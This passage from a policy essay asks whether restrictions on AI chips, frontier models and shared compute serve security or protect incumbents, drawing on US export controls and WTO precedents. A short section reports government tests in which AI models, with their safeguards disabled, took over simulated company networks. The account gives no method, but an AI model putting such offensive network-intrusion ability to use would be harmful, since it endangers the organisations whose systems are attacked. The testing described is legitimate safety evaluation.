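A government would also owe compensation whether or not its security reasons for withholding technology were honest. The United States would have to compensate China for withholding chips that might strengthen the Chinese army, which no American government is likely to accept.

Sykes, whose work on regulatory protectionism appeared in the opening section, favours a third course, a return to the flexibility and diplomacy that he argues made the old GATT better at handling disputes (*Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System*, Freedom Frequency). The settlement between Japan and South Korea shows that diplomacy can end a technology denial that litigation did not, though the country denied access may have to give way. South Korea recovered its access to bulk licences after accepting the cost of a dispute unrelated to hydrogen fluoride, and Japan never had to disclose the cases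 of mismanagement it had cited.

The two complaints call for different remedies. Japan kept granting licences, so South Korea's measurable loss might have been small, and compensation would not have addressed its real grievance. South Korea would have gained more from a reviewer who could examine the undisclosed cases in confidence. In the Chinese case, the United States has stated its reasons openly. The harder questions are whether the restrictions go further than those reasons justify and how to value years of delay to a whole industry. A panel that only estimated the harm's monetary value could not answer the first question and would struggle with the second.

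## AI chips and restricted AI models, 2022–2026

The United States introduced the chip controls that China challenged at the WTO as a measure against the Chinese military. In 2025 and 2026, the US government added other terms to chip sales, including a share of the seller's revenue and priority for American customers. Concern about weapons does not easily explain these terms. AI companies have also begun to withhold some of their own models and discoveries, so a private firm can now refuse access to an applicant it competes with.

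### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that China used these to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses.

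The military aim is credible for supercomputers and the chips inside them. It is less obvious for flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, but the rules also covered plants in China that made flash chips with 128 or more layers. Officials would by default deny a licence for a plant owned by a Chinese company, but would consider a multinational's plant in China case by case. This spared established foreign memory makers and held back their Chinese competitors. But ownership also matters to security, since a Chinese company is less able to refuse China's army, so the distinction is consistent with either protectionism or a security aim.

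A better defence of applying the controls to a whole country is that if inspectors cannot visit buyers, a supplier cannot safely approve the harmless ones individually. The bureau complained that some host governments prevented its staff from checking how buyers used American goods.

### Country caps, January to May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the government extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule barred chip sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the rule also controlled model weights, the learned numbers in a trained AI model.

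Safety could explain a cap on how many chips a third country can buy, because the country might resell them to China or rent them to Chinese companies. But a cap is an imprecise safeguard, because the risk of diversion depends more on who runs a data centre than on how many chips the country has bought. A capped country might also have had to rent computing time from American cloud companies instead of building its own data centres, which would have given those companies more business.

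The caps never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had protested, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the decision, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. The caps therefore offered no protection to Nvidia, the leading American chip supplier.

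### Licences for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In August it let the sales resume on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the revenue, as Capital Brief (2025) reported. Nvidia estimated that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in a quarter, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million.

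The H20 chip did not change between April and August, so either the April refusal was broader than safety required, or officials accepted a danger in return for money when they licensed it in August. They may have decided that the H20 was less dangerous than they had thought, but that would have been a reason to license it without payment. The payment, a share of later revenue, is not quite the application fee that US law forbids, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late August that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

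Safety alone therefore cannot explain the payment. Protectionism does not explain it well either, because the payment made an American product more expensive to sell. Nvidia warned investors that such a demand could benefit competitors that did not have to pay. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was nevertheless presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology.

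In December 2025 President Trump then announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This time the government put the payment into law by imposing a 25 percent tariff, on 14 January 2026, on certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that a parallel licensing rule required independent testing in the United States before export and kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else.

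Chips made in Asia therefore had to enter the United States, where they became liable for the tariff, before they could go to China. A performance check is a genuine security condition, but a laboratory in Taiwan could have done it just as well. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxed the chips when they entered the country. Like the launch quotas of the 1990s, the payment was a commercial condition attached to a security licence.

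### American customers first

The January rule also put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must certify that a sale to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Other conditions deal directly with misuse, such as requirements that the Chinese buyer screen its own customers and that the exporter list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

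The 50 percent limit would be a strange way to contain a military danger, because it rises with American purchases. China could buy 300,000 of a chip if American customers had bought 600,000, and twice as many if American purchases doubled, even though the Chinese army could do more with the larger number.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States, which needs to maintain its "technological superiority". If the danger is falling behind, a relative limit makes sense, and so does serving American buyers first. The bureau also had a commercial reason for allowing the sales. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a bureau announcement.

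The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that six senators from both parties introduced that November, would go further. Before exporting advanced chips to China or other "countries of concern", a company would have to offer them to American buyers for at least 15 business days and give preference to any who wanted them. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, could not foresee one in the next 12 months, and was not offering foreigners better prices or terms. The government would have to deny an export licence without that certification.

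A desire to stay ahead of China could explain a right of first refusal for American buyers, since each chip they buy adds to the American lead. Fear of what a Chinese buyer might do with a chip does not explain it, because a chip poses the same risk in China whether or not an American wanted it. Neither motive explains the clause on prices, because a discount helps a Chinese company compete with an American one without making the chip more powerful.

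The bill would also let "trusted" American companies install chips in most countries without the licence a foreign company might need. The trusted companies would have to guard against diversion and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The standards for trusted status would also include an industrial policy measure, a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.

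American cloud companies and AI developers would gain most from the bill, because they buy the same chips as their Chinese competitors and would face less competition for them. The bill would hurt chip sellers. Brookings, an American research institute, published an argument that it could undermine America's lead in AI by damaging the global market for American chips. The Senate had included the proposal in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House of Representatives had left it out of its version.

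Preserving a lead can be a sincere security aim, as it was for NATO in the Cold War. But under that aim, almost any commercial advantage in AI also counts as a security advantage. Protectionism is easier to detect in how the United States treats companies that compete with American firms but come from countries that are not its military rivals.

### The controls in late 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can install without one.

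The US government has more control over American companies than over foreign ones, which justifies treating them somewhat differently. But if the rule offered the same exclusion to foreign companies that accepted American audits, it would be narrower and less useful to American cloud companies.

The rule's other main control is more even-handed, because it depends on the customer's nationality, not the data centre's. It requires a licence for chips destined for any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 570 chips of the highest performance that the January rule opened to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to stop customers from using rented computing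 to get around the chip restrictions. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

American policy still allows licences to sell H200 chips to China, but Nvidia has stopped using them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt in November without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

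### Nvidia's losses and opposition

American suppliers' losses from the controls are the strongest evidence against the charge of protectionism, as such losses were for the earlier listings that Crosignani and colleagues studied. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge and its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. Shares in AMD, the other American company affected, fell 7.6 percent.

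Nvidia also fought the controls. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision, and in April 2026 called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia's losses from the chip restrictions and its lobbying against them rule out the simplest charge of protectionism, that Washington imposed them to help American chipmakers. The restrictions could still have benefited Nvidia's American customers. They have also protected Chinese chipmakers, whose home market has lost its leading foreign supplier. The Chinese government seems to have partly welcomed this, since it urged local firms not to use Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington allowed its sale.

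Nvidia has softened its opposition. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud companies to verify who and where their users are, and would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers. By then it had less to lose, since the $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion. It was also under pressure because Huang was about to face senators' questions about the smuggling of its chips into China.

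### Models that can hack

Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, has restricted access to its Claude Mythos models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Companies with access to such a model can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do, and may also build better security products than companies without access. A security firm that was refused access could fairly ask whether the developer chose users based on the importance of the software they maintain, which is relevant to safety, or on how much they spend.

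Independent tests support the safety case for restricting these models. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary customer therefore could not expect the same result against a real company. An applicant who is refused access can still read the evidence and dispute it, which is impossible with a Wassenaar denial notice.

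The same tests make it harder to justify withholding an older model indefinitely. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards. If those safeguards work, Anthropic could presumably offer Mythos Preview more widely on similar terms, and continuing to refuse whole groups of users would restrict access more than the danger requires. If they do not work, restricting Mythos Preview achieves little, because attackers can use Astra, the stronger model. A temporary restriction is easier to defend because it gives software makers time to fix their products.

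### Unpublished cryptography findings

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to research results on weaknesses their AI had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked them to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

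This secrecy protects no obvious market, because neither company's main business is selling encryption. But both companies can continue research that their safeguards make harder for customers, an advantage similar to the exemptions some states give their own firms. Foreign governments have a different reason for concern, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and may have learned of weaknesses in other countries' systems before those countries did.

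The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. This argument from foreign availability suggests a restriction with an end date. The companies would first warn those who maintain the affected systems, then publish once the maintainers had had time to replace them.

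### Distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models to build competitors. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as standard.

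A developer may freely distil its own model, or someone else's with permission, so distillation is not inherently theft. But this doesn't answer the complaint that these companies broke their terms of access. Stealing a model's weights or using false identities to get around a ban would be wrong regardless of what the resulting model could do.

The narrower safety objection to distillation is that a distilled model may reproduce a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards, making that skill available to people the original developer would have refused. This is a reason to block American and Chinese companies alike from collecting answers about hacking or weapons on a large scale, but not to stop someone from distilling a model that translates contracts.

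The terms of service mainly concern competition, since they depend on whether the user is building a rival product, not on whether that product is dangerous. This is an ordinary commercial interest, like that of the seller in the opening section whose information would help a competitor, and a company can protect it openly through its contracts. Protecting it becomes disguised protectionism if the company or its government presents every competing Chinese model trained this way as a security threat.

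How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is uncertain. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

Refusing access to an American model matters less if the applicant can download a similar one. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A month later it ranked first among models with published weights on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best of these models are still some months behind the leading American ones.

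The remaining gap gives an American developer a safety reason to restrict only its newest and most dangerous models. Refusing a customer also has limited commercial benefit, because the customer can turn to Moonshot. A developer that kept refusing access after an equally capable open model appeared would lose sales without preventing much harm. However, open foreign models can become less available again. Alibaba, for example, did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, the flagship model it launched in November.

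Moonshot has also given up some performance for safety, without keeping any competitor out of its market. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. But the previous model had scored only 33 percent, so even the weakened version made much more hacking ability available to the public.

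### A limit on capability as a possible cartel

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

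An agreement that worked would be a cartel in the economic sense, because the companies would jointly sell less capable models than competition would have produced. It could also raise problems under competition law, because a private agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would lack the exemption that covers refusals ordered by a government. The more useful question is the one that arose over the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whether the members are agreeing on safeguards or protecting a market. The details would matter:

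| Term | Agreement on safeguards | Protection of a market |
|---|---|---|
| When a company may pass a limit | Once it shows adequate safeguards | Once the other members are ready to follow |
| Who judges the safeguards | Independent testers | The leading companies |
| Who may join | Any developer, on the same terms | Only those the members accept |
| What members discuss | Incidents and test methods | Prices, customers and release dates |

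The proposal fits the middle column on the first point, because a company that demonstrated its safeguards could move ahead. A cap on capability by itself would restrain the leaders first and help challengers catch up, since a company two years behind could keep improving while OpenAI waited at the limit. But the proposal would protect the leaders if only they could afford to prove that a model was safe, or if they persuaded governments to deny chips to developers who stayed outside the agreement.

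The choice of measure could also favour one company over another. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A company especially good at reinforcement learning could then keep advancing while the limit held back its competitors.

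Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on a better approach and published Anthropic's perplexity figures. Competition authorities often worry when rivals share such information privately, because it helps the rivals coordinate. Publishing the figures reduces that risk, since customers and smaller developers can see them too.

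## How screening AI workloads could shield incumbents

The capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would bind only companies that accepted them. Under other proposals, governments would cap AI computing for everyone, so someone would have to decide who may use the computing power the cap allows. No shared compute facility of this kind exists, so there are no refusals to study, and the argument that its screening could become protectionist is based on how the proposed bodies would work.

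### Proposals for capped computing

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international consortium that alone could train AI models above a computing limit. They suggested 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger jobs outside the consortium. A footnote adds that the consortium could run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outsiders would use remotely while its operators monitored their use. The compute bank comes closest to a shared compute facility, but the proposal includes no procedure for refusing a job.

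*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips, and states would share only the supervision. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing before a run that needs approval can start, and either may refuse or demand changes.

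Two other proposals would pool computing resources. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as its model and favours a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing human-level AI. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies share the cost of a computing cluster, which typically costs about ten times as much as a single large training run.

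AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has "basically no detail" on how governments would decide which uses of computing to allow. It contrasts this with WTO dispute settlement, which is supposed to limit how governments use their bargaining power. One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case, but that this would still be better than the current situation.

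Public computing pools already exist without a global cap. EuroHPC, which pools publicly owned supercomputers, offers European users capacity for AI training, although *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that it is far from being governed by those users. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the consortium for one shared European quantum computer can decide whether commercial users get time and how much. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for more public facilities that serve developing countries and give priority to uses in the public interest. An applicant rejected by one of these pools can still rent computing time from a cloud company.

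A global cap is a distant prospect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and dependent on monitoring technology that is not ready. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

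### Screening a drug-design model

Suppose a hypothetical firm of 40 people in a middle-income country applies to train a model that designs protein drugs. The model would compete with one that an incumbent already rents to pharmaceutical companies. The facility refuses the job because of biological risk. The risk is real, since a model that can design a protein to enter human cells and deliver a medicine might also help someone design a toxin.

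The firm's training run would take 5 × 10²³ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a run of that size. Their draft also encourages drug discovery research and lets officials presume approval for medical technology. But the presumption is optional, and officials worried about misuse as well as superintelligence might not grant it to a model that designs proteins.

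Under the draft treaty, an applicant must show officials all its training code and data. Inspectors may not take storage devices away, but a reviewer who works for a competitor can still remember a good idea. Officials may also refuse a run if they think they have too little access to the data. If a drug-design firm had licensed patient records from hospitals that forbade disclosure, its application could fail, while an incumbent that owned its data could comply.

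Officials then classify the job by the type of danger it poses. A broad category, such as "models that design proteins active in the human body", would cover every product that could compete with the incumbent's. A narrower category, such as models that can design toxins deadlier than known ones, would require the facility to test what a model can do, which is difficult before it is trained.

Similar problems arise if a cap applies only to some kinds of work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift computing power away from research on more capable models. In their example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its computing power for such research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under a cap on capabilities research, an official could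 favour an incumbent by classing an update to its model as customer service and a newcomer's first model as capabilities research.

The draft treaty also limits approved runs to techniques on an official list. The limit has a good safety reason, since the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, and a cap on computing would mean little if that continued. But a small firm's best chance against a richer competitor may be a new technique that needs less computing, while established firms are more likely to have their methods on the list already.

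Many of the people best able to assess a computing job are employed by competitors of the developer that submitted it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider conflicts of interest when choosing researchers for their proposed consortium, but do not discuss who would review outsiders' jobs. A reviewer who has spent years on an incumbent's safety team may sincerely regard that company's precautions as the minimum.

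The draft's article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and does not require them to give reasons. If the drug-design firm had enough cash for 18 months, a year's delay could ruin it even if no one refused the job. CoCom's members made the same complaint about American delays, but as governments they could raise it at the next weekly meeting.

A facility might approve a firm's AI workload only if the firm builds a secure site costing $5 million. That would be 1 percent of the cost of a $500 million project but half the cost of a $10 million one. The condition may still be justified, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it is stolen from a small company. It becomes suspicious if the firm could get the same protection more cheaply by leaving the model on the facility's own computers.

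Existing holders of computing power might avoid parts of this process. The draft treaty would let companies keep running models that they had trained above the limit before the treaty took effect. There were between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Companies could also train these models further, up to 10²³ FLOP, while a newcomer could not lawfully train an equivalent from scratch. Many of the models' weights were already public, so a ban on them would be hard to enforce. The exemption would still favour companies that had trained large models before the treaty. The United States similarly favoured older launcher programmes when it refused to encourage any that it had not supported before 1987.

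### When a reviewer gains from refusing

A simple model identifies the jobs most exposed to this kind of bias. Let p be the probability that a job leads to serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of letting the job run. A fair reviewer refuses when the expected harm exceeds the benefit:

pH > B

A reviewer who would privately gain G from the refusal refuses when

pH + G > B

The fair reviewer approves jobs whose expected harm is between B − G and B, while the biased reviewer wrongly refuses them. Both approve safer jobs and refuse more dangerous ones. However, if G is larger than B, the biased reviewer refuses even a harmless job.

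Suppose the drug-design model would bring benefits worth $40 million, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that caused $300 billion of damage. The expected harm is $30 million, which is less than the benefits, so a fair reviewer approves. A reviewer acting for the incumbent also counts the $15 million the incumbent would gain from a refusal. That brings the total against approval to $45 million, so this reviewer refuses.

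G measures only the gain that the reviewer cares about. An employee on loan from the incumbent might care little about the incumbent's profits, and G would then be small. The gain need not be financial. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* points out that states hosting the leading AI companies may share the technology's benefits to advance their own geopolitical interests, and such a state could withhold computing time for the same reason. If two inspectors can each veto a job, as in the draft treaty, the job has to satisfy whichever of them has more to gain from refusing it.

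### Why a cap raises the gain

Under ordinary export controls, a refused buyer can look for another supplier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the features that make computing power suitable for international controls: advanced AI needs it, large clusters are detectable, and it is physical, so its owner can keep others from using it. If every country enforced the same cap, these features would also leave the drug-design firm without a lawful alternative. The firm's training run would take about a year on the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and the run would still need approval because of its size.

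A refusal also frees computing time for someone else. Without a cap, this hardly matters to an incumbent that can buy more chips, but under a cap, the refused firm's hours may be the only ones available. Suppose $8 million of the incumbent's $15 million gain comes from keeping the new drug-design model off the market, and $7 million from using the freed computing time. Without that $7 million, expected harm plus private gain would be $38 million, less than the $40 million benefit, and even the biased reviewer would approve.

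A full facility also has to turn away harmless jobs, so a reviewer who wanted to exclude the firm could give its job a low priority without claiming it was dangerous. An auction would remove that discretion, but incumbents could outbid the firm. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests using revenue from auctions of computing permits to pay for audits and evaluations in countries that lack them. That would help the firm's country assess AI systems, but it would not give the firm computing time.

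The cap would protect incumbents less if a large state stayed outside it. At the September 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, President Xi promoted a Chinese-led open-source AI network for developing economies, according to Hsiao. A firm refused by an American-led facility might get help from that network, so the refusal would benefit incumbents less and do less for safety. The research transparency that AI Futures Project recommends would also reduce incumbents' gains, since competitors could learn the incumbents' methods even if they had to wait for computing time.

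### Why the file does not reveal the motive

The facility's file on the drug-design firm might contain the application, the reviewer's estimates of danger and benefit, and the reasons for refusal. If the reviewer put the chance of an attack at 1.4 in 10,000, the expected harm is $42 million and refusal is the correct decision. An honest but cautious reviewer could have given the same estimate as a biased one who privately believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 and raised it just enough to justify a refusal.

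Nobody can accurately measure such a small probability for a model that does not yet exist, so a second expert could not prove either figure wrong. If the file disclosed that the reviewer worked for the incumbent, it would show an opportunity for bias, but the reviewer might have refused anyway, and even the reviewer may not know whether bias affected the decision. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the refusal with how the facility treated similar applicants.

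### The danger of approving too much

A facility that feared accusations of protectionism might approve jobs it should refuse. It would be most tempted to do so when the applicant came from a developing country, since many of these countries already resent the supplier regimes. ICT4Peace (2026) calls for development cooperation to treat access to computing as infrastructure. If donors took that view, refusing the drug-design firm could look like denying aid to a poor country as well as protectionism.

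The same model covers this error. Let C be what a reviewer expects to lose from being accused of protectionism. That reviewer refuses only when pH − C > B, and so wrongly approves jobs whose expected harm is between B and B + C. With a benefit of $40 million, and with G and C both equal to $15 million, the decisions are:

| Expected harm (millions) | Fair reviewer | Reviewer who gains from refusing | Reviewer who fears the accusation |
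|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| $30 | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| $50 | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |
| $60 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Wrongful approval is the worse error once we allow for mistakes about the probability of an attack, even though the table shows the two errors as equally costly. If the true chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from the drug-design model would be $300 million. A wrongful refusal costs at most the $40 million benefit, and the facility can reverse the decision if the firm survives. The harm from an attack would be irreversible, and the victims might live in countries that had no say in the decision.

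A reviewer might feel both pressures, which could partly cancel out, but they would affect applicants unequally. A powerful government can make an accusation of protectionism very damaging, so a reviewer might approve a dangerous job from one of its companies. American and Chinese inspectors with vetoes could also trade approvals, each accepting a doubtful job from the other's country. The drug-design firm's government would have no veto to bargain with and might have little influence over the facility. Reviewers' fear of being called protectionist would therefore help that firm least, even though it is the applicant most exposed to protectionism.

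## Rules for deciding which AI workloads to refuse

A facility's file on the drug-design firm would seldom show whether a reviewer refused out of caution or self-interest, so the facility needs rules that limit what reviewers can do regardless of their motives. Trade law, export control, competition law and nuclear fuel supply all offer precedents. Some of these precedents only partly worked, for reasons that would also apply to AI.

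### Binding incumbents to the same limits

Article XX of the GATT, which allows exceptions for aims such as health and conservation, still has a proviso against arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade restrictions. The security exception lost that proviso in 1947. According to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained in October 1946 that governments often misused rules on animal and plant health for "indirect protection". A later draft of the health clause required the importing country to have "corresponding domestic safeguards". Delegates in Geneva deleted this requirement because it would be difficult to implement and they thought the proviso already prevented abuse.

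The proviso sometimes achieved little. In 1979 the United States banned Canadian tuna after Canada seized American fishing boats. A GATT panel did not consider the ban a disguised restriction, noting that the United States had publicly announced it as a trade measure. Canada replied that an announcement was not enough. It had a point, because a government can announce a measure and still hide its reasons.

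Under the stricter clause on conserving natural resources, a government that limits exports to conserve a resource must also restrict production or consumption at home. In *China – Rare Earths* (2014), China defended its export duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum as environmental protection and its export quotas as conservation under this clause, but the panel rejected both defences, according to USTR's *US wins victory in rare earths dispute with China*. ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* explains that a key difficulty for China was the lack of matching limits on domestic producers. Murphy (2014) reports that the panel concluded the quotas served industrial policy and gave Chinese manufacturers preferential use of the minerals.

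According to Third World Network, China had domestic conservation measures, which its commerce ministry said the panel had recognised as comprehensive. A government can therefore run a genuine conservation programme and still design its export limits to favour local buyers, and it could do the same with an AI safety programme.

The ruling on appeal was less strict about matching. Bond and Trachtman note in *China–Rare Earths* that the Appellate Body found no separate requirement of even-handedness in the conservation clause, and argue that the proviso's ban on discrimination should ensure even-handedness instead. According to InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties, the Appellate Body did agree that a panel should focus on a measure's design and structure. That approach suits AI because nobody can measure the sales lost when a facility refuses to let a developer train a model.

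Even-handed rules for a compute facility apply any limit on applicants to incumbents' own runs as well, including runs on computers outside the facility. If protein-design models must pass a test for toxin design, that requirement also covers the incumbent's model and each update to it. This would prevent an official from treating a newcomer's first model as dangerous research while treating the incumbent's update as customer service.

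A rule worded the same for every company can still favor some of them. A ban on new large training runs, for example, spares companies that already have large models. The limit should therefore depend on what a model can do and who can use it, regardless of when its owner trained it. The delegates of 1947 doubted that anyone could compare safeguards in different countries, but a facility could compare an applicant's safeguards with an incumbent's more easily if the same inspectors supervised both.

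### Evidence of danger and the narrower measure

When governments founded the WTO, they adopted more detailed tests for food safety and technical standards. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety, requires a government to base its rules on a risk assessment. If the science is incomplete, the government can act provisionally, but it must seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. It can choose how much risk to accept, even none, but it cannot make arbitrary distinctions between comparable situations if they result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

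Australia failed the consistency test in 1998. It banned fresh, chilled and frozen Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, but admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. The Appellate Body counted this difference in treatment as evidence of a disguised restriction on trade, and nobody had to prove what Australian officials were thinking. An applicant to a compute facility could make the same argument if reviewers refused its protein model but approved a chemistry model more likely to help someone poison people.

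The comparison depends on which cases are chosen. A reviewer can nearly always find some difference between two AI models, so the facility would have to decide beforehand which differences matter. These would be differences in what the models can do and who could obtain them, not in who would lose sales.

Under trade law, a measure can also fail because a milder one would have worked. In 1990 a GATT panel reviewed Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes. After hearing from a World Health Organization expert, the panel accepted that smoking was a serious health risk but ruled that the ban was not necessary. Thailand could have discouraged smoking without favouring its own cigarettes, for example by banning all cigarette advertising. Under the food-safety agreement, the milder measure must be feasible, significantly less restrictive to trade and able to achieve the government's chosen level of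 protection. A facility under a similar rule could therefore keep its strict standards, and would have to accept a milder condition only if that condition made the job equally safe. The WTO's plausibility test for security measures does not include this comparison with milder measures.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards and accepts national security as a legitimate aim, favors rules about performance over rules about design. A fire-safety rule, for example, might specify how long a door must resist flames but not its material. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead regulates design by limiting approved runs to techniques on an official list. A performance rule would let the drug-design firm use a new technique if the resulting model passed the safety tests. A technique that greatly reduced the computing needed would still be a problem for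 a cap on computing, so the facility might have to count the saving against the firm's allowance.

Reviewers cannot test a model before it exists, but they can divide its training into stages, test for the dangerous ability after each one, and stop the run if it appears. They could also exclude hazardous data or keep the finished model on the facility's own computers. They would refuse a workload only as a last resort, and would have to explain why each milder condition fell short.

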